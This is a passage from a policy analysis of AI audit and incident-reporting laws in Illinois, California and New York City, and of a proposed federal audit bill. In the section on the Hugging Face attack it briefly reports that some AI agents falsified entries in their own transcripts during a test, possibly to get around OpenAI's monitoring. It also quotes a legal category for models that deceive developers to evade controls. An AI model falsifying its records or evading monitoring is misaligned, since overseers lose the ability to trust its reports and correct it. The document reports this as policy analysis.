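The developer must publish the audit within 30 days of receiving it. It may redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. Unlike METR at Anthropic, the auditor has no explicit right to dispute a redaction publicly, and the developer can impose confidentiality requirements.

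State officials also receive the redacted version. If a developer cut an embarrassing passage and called it a trade secret, the officials who ought to object could not read it. They could go to court for the original, which the developer must keep for as long as the model is in use and for five years afterwards, but they would first need a reason to suspect something.

Only the Attorney General can sue for a penalty under the Act. The maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A developer that skipped its first audit could therefore pay no more than Brundage and colleagues' lowest cost estimate for an AAL-2 audit. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, a $1 million penalty is 0.2% of revenue, whereas the EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of turnover. Bad publicity would probably harm the company more than the penalty.

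From 2027, Illinois will also bar large developers from operating a frontier model in the state unless they file an annual disclosure statement. The penalty for operating without one is $1,000 a day. The statement only identifies the company, its owners and its contacts, so although the requirement resembles a licence, a developer with very poor audit results could still meet it.

### California's registered auditors

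California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws about auditors on 9 September 2026. From 1 January 2029, the compulsory one, *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026), bars anyone from offering, selling or conducting a "covered AI audit" without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency. A covered audit examines the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law.

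An auditor registers by giving its contact details, qualifications, the laws it audits against, a description of up to 500 words and a standard procedure. The law does not require an exam or an inspection of past work. The agency must state on its website that registration is not an endorsement, but developers may well advertise a "state-registered" audit.

The independence rules are more demanding:

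- An auditor can't take on a company if it has a financial, business or other relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its judgement. Reasonable payment for the audit does not count.
- It can't audit its own work. Goodfire, for example, could not do a covered audit of a monitoring system that it had materially helped OpenAI to design.
- Nobody who had material responsibility for the subject at the company in the previous 12 months can work on the audit.
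- Nobody working on the audit can seek or accept a job with the company until it is over.

An earlier draft would have made auditors wait 12 months after an audit before joining the company they had audited. The final law has no such waiting period, so an auditor could apply for a job there within days of finishing the report. This is a serious weakness because AI companies and auditors hire from the same small pool of people.

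AB 1405 requires the auditor to tell the company about any important gaps in the evidence or access the auditor had. Few published evaluations of leading models include much detail about access, so sharing this information outside the company would be an improvement. But the auditor is required to give its report only to the company, which does not have to publish it.

People who test models from outside probably don't need to register. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, for example, counted Grok's images without examining the company's internal controls. It is less clear whether a watchdog would need to register if it used leaked documents to check whether a developer had followed its safety framework. The agency can write detailed rules and could use them to exempt such work.

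Anyone can report a registered auditor for misconduct. The agency may then investigate, and may remove the auditor from the register after giving it a chance to respond or correct the problem. If the auditor is a licensed accountant, the California Board of Accountancy investigates instead.

Citizen Portal reports that the California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 premature because no objective standards existed for judging auditors. The Chamber's representative, Laura Bennett, told legislators that a register without standards would encourage audits of questionable quality. Her concern about registration was reasonable, because a buyer can learn very little from it about an auditor's skill.

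### The voluntary verification organisations

The second law partly answers that objection. As set out in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), it creates a higher status, the independent verification organisation, for auditors that have shown the state they can assess AI risks. The agency must consider an applicant's technical staff, methods, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies it assesses. The agency must also write procedures for suspending an organisation, for reasons that include poor documentation and cybersecurity lapses.

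The agency must bring together AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies to develop the standards. The engineers know how the systems work, and competitors have some reason to stop each other from writing easy rules. But the companies also share an interest in standards they can all meet cheaply.

SB 813 explicitly does not require any company to hire a verification organisation or undergo an audit. The organisations must report to the state every year on their methods and funding, but not on their findings.

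### What an audit is worth in court

Audits are voluntary in California, so developers need a reason to commission one. The first version of SB 813 would have given them a strong one by letting them use a model's certification by a private body, approved by the Attorney General, as a defence when someone sued over an injury or damage. A later draft weakened this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could try to disprove. The legislature dropped both provisions.

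Under the final law, the fact that someone performed an audit to the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. According to Mondaq, courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor, but the exact meaning is unclear. Because the clause refers to the fact of the audit and not to its result, a developer might try to get credit for an audit that it failed, though the injured person's lawyer would presumably ask to read it.

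The dropped versions would have let a company buy protection from lawsuits by finding a lenient certifier. The final version avoids this risk but gives developers less reason to pay for an audit. The law firm Cooley warns that audit findings may become evidence in investigations and lawsuits, and that regulators can use a report to see where a company's practice differs from its policy. It advises developers to review the role of legal privilege, the rule that keeps some communications with lawyers confidential. Developers worried about these risks must still have an audit in Illinois, but in California they can choose not to request one.

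### The Executive Order

On 18 September Newsom signed Executive Order N-9-26, which speeds up the implementation of both laws. Mondaq reports that the criteria for verification organisations are now due by 1 May 2027. It gives both 1 May and 1 December 2027 as the opening date for the register of auditors, but either date is well before the ban on unregistered audits takes effect in 2029.

The Order also told the agency to consult national experts and send recommendations to the governor's office by 16 November 2026. They had to consider whether four measures were feasible and would work:

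1. placing verification organisations inside the companies that build the most advanced models;
2. having these organisations check the companies' safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments;
3. a "kill switch" for such models that the government has verified;
4. wider reporting of incidents, to include loss of control over a model.

The first two recommendations would address the main gap in California's laws, which regulate auditors without giving them anything to audit. But recommendations do not bind developers, and forcing a company to admit auditors would probably take a new law.

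California can also put pressure on developers as a customer. Fredly (2026), in *Newsom signs order requiring AI companies to prevent misuse*, describes an earlier order, from March, that told agencies to recommend within 120 days new certifications for companies that want to do business with the state. According to The American Bazaar, the companies would vouch for their own governance and safety protections. The state would still have to trust these statements, although a company could lose its contract for making a false one.

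### Why the Hugging Face attack was not reportable

California's main law on advanced models, California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), requires developers to report "critical safety incidents". The reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025), and the Attorney General can seek penalties for non-compliance. Illinois copied California's definition almost exactly. It covers four kinds of event:

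1. someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury;
2. a catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm;
3. a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
4. a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to bring out such deception.

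Goyal and colleagues say that the attack did not trigger mandatory reporting. This fits the definition, since there were no reports that the attack hurt anyone and the damage was far below $1 billion.

The fourth kind of event is the closest fit. Some agents falsified entries in their own transcripts during a test designed to measure hacking, not deception. A regulator could argue that they were trying to get around OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI could reply that the falsified entries were small experiments and did not show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The developer decides first whether an event qualifies, much as employers in New York City decide whether the city's audit law covers their hiring tools.

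SB 53's definition of a reportable incident leaves out near misses. Aviation regulators collect reports of planes that almost collided so they can find safety problems before a crash. A loss of control that hurts nobody is similar evidence about an AI company's safeguards, but SB 53 doesn't require the company to disclose it.

Illinois would have had no stronger claim to a report than California, although it gives developers only 72 hours to file one, while California gives them 15 days. Both states exempt these reports from public-records requests, so an outside auditor would not learn of an incident from them. Ziosi (2026) says in *Trust but Verify* that California needs to ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Widening the definition to cover loss of control, as the Order suggests, would largely achieve this, provided the definition does not require that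 someone be hurt.

### The federal bill and the secret framework

A federal requirement may follow. The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 in the House, would make the largest AI companies submit their models to independent audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI supports parts of the bill, including the audits. This was the first time the company had backed a federal requirement for outsiders to assess developers' work. The bill has supporters in both parties. Ted Lieu, a Democrat who co-chairs the House AI caucus, called in September for a committee vote, so most of the legislative process still remained.

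A developer can support audits in principle without committing to much. An auditor who can choose which models to test and question any employee has a very different job from one who only reads the documents the developer provides. If the final Act let developers decide what was relevant, it could require an audit every year and still leave auditors dependent on developers' goodwill.

The FRONTIER Act could also replace the audit in Illinois. SB 315 lets a developer comply with a federal law instead if the state has designated that law as equivalent. The federal law must require independent audits at least substantially equivalent to those in Illinois, so a FRONTIER Act without such audits should not qualify.

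The White House has its own arrangement for reviewing models before release. An executive order of 2 June 2026 gave the administration 60 days to write a framework under which developers can submit a model up to 30 days before launch. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that officials showed a draft to OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others on 4 August but had no plans to publish it. The review is voluntary, and the order says it is not a licensing requirement. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to having "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

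There may be good reasons to keep some of the tests secret, since a developer that knew them could train a model to pass. But the public also can't find out which models qualify for review. If the government approves a model, the public can't judge how much that approval is worth.

The government can stop a release without a licensing law. In June it put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which effectively took them off the market, then worked with the company on security before they went back on sale. That precedent may make developers feel that the review is not entirely voluntary.

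The federal government may also try to block state AI laws. The American Bazaar mentions a federal task force to challenge state AI regulations. Tech Jacks Solutions reports that in March the administration recommended that Congress let federal rules override state ones. If Congress did this without passing the FRONTIER Act, Illinois could lose its audit requirement before the first audit takes place. Illinois has similarly barred its own cities from regulating frontier models.

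### Who controls the auditor

In all three places, the company picks its own auditor.

| | New York City | Illinois | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the company have an audit? | Yes, if its hiring tool is covered | Yes, every year from 2028 | No |
| Who selects the auditor? | The employer | The developer | The developer, from the register once the ban starts in 2029 |
| Who pays? | Usually the employer or the tool's maker | The developer; the fee can't depend on the result | The developer; a verification organisation's fee can't depend on the result |
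| Who supervises the auditor? | No dedicated body | No dedicated body | The Government Operations Agency, or the Board of Accountancy for accountants |
| Who can remove the auditor? | The employer, by hiring another | The developer, by hiring another | The agency, by striking it off the register; the developer, by hiring another |
| Who gets the report? | The public gets a summary | The public and the state get a redacted copy | The developer |

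None of these laws stops a developer from replacing an auditor for being too critical. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind AB 1405, told Jefferson Public Radio in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that evaluators feel they must be careful what they say if they want developers to invite them back. The researchers who investigated OpenAI in August admitted to a similar worry in their report, which makes her account plausible.

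### Private auditors or public inspectors

Supporters of private auditors usually point to accounting. The Transparency Coalition, which advised legislators on the Illinois and California bills, argues in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* that audit firms stake their reputation on every set of accounts they sign. Its example is Arthur Andersen, which approved Enron's books and collapsed as a result.

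Arthur Andersen faced consequences for its failure, but only after Enron's investors had lost their money. An AI auditor also has fewer potential customers than an accounting firm. If only a handful of developers are large enough for the Illinois law to apply, upsetting one of them could cost an auditor a big part of its income. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares the situation to that of the rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could shop around for the rating they wanted.

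A better argument for private auditors is their range of skills. Guidelines from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, call for expertise in subjects from cybersecurity to mental health, and few public bodies could employ specialists in all of them. The group's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says that it is still notoriously difficult to build tests that measure what assessors want to measure. If several auditors compete, a developer is less likely to face the same flawed test every year.

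A public inspectorate would not risk losing a client, and it could have a legal right to enter, choose what to examine and act on what it found. EU law already provides for a version of this, but the Commission had not used it by early December and may struggle to hire enough experts. A single American state would probably find recruiting even harder. Public inspectors are also not necessarily more open, as the White House framework shows, and a government that wants its own companies to win may not want to learn about their problems.

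American accounting combines the two systems, with private firms doing the audits and a public board inspecting the firms. No state has set up public inspection of AI auditors. California's agency can investigate an auditor after receiving a report of misconduct, but the law does not tell it to check audits routinely. New York City also relied on complaints, and received two. When the Comptroller's staff re-examined 32 companies that the city had already checked, they found many more potential violations. Re-examining a sample of audits every year would take far fewer people than inspecting every developer, but the state would need to see the auditors' working papers, and a developer in Illinois could prevent that by forbidding the auditor to take notes.

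The other change would be to stop developers from paying their auditors directly. Siegel-Singh wants companies and governments to pay into a common pool that funds the evaluators, and Jefferson Public Radio reports that Anthropic has endorsed the idea. Illinois already has a way to collect the money, because it charges each large developer a share of the Act's administrative costs. For the pool to make auditors more independent, someone other than the developer would also have to assign them. Otherwise, an auditor who wanted to be rehired would still have to be careful not to displease the developer.

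More than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September asking developers to admit several groups of evaluators, give each the same access as their own safety staff, and leave them full editorial control. A single lenient auditor would then matter less, because another group might contradict it. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology warns, however, that companies tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy a law, and that assessors then find it harder to bring about deeper changes. Developers may share less with an auditor the state sends than with one they invited. An auditor with a weak right of access could learn less than METR does at Anthropic, so any law that takes the choice of auditor away from developers also needs to specify what the auditor can demand.

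Virginia has asked a state commission to recommend how to license independent AI auditors, and the Transparency Coalition expects legislators to consider a bill in early 2027.
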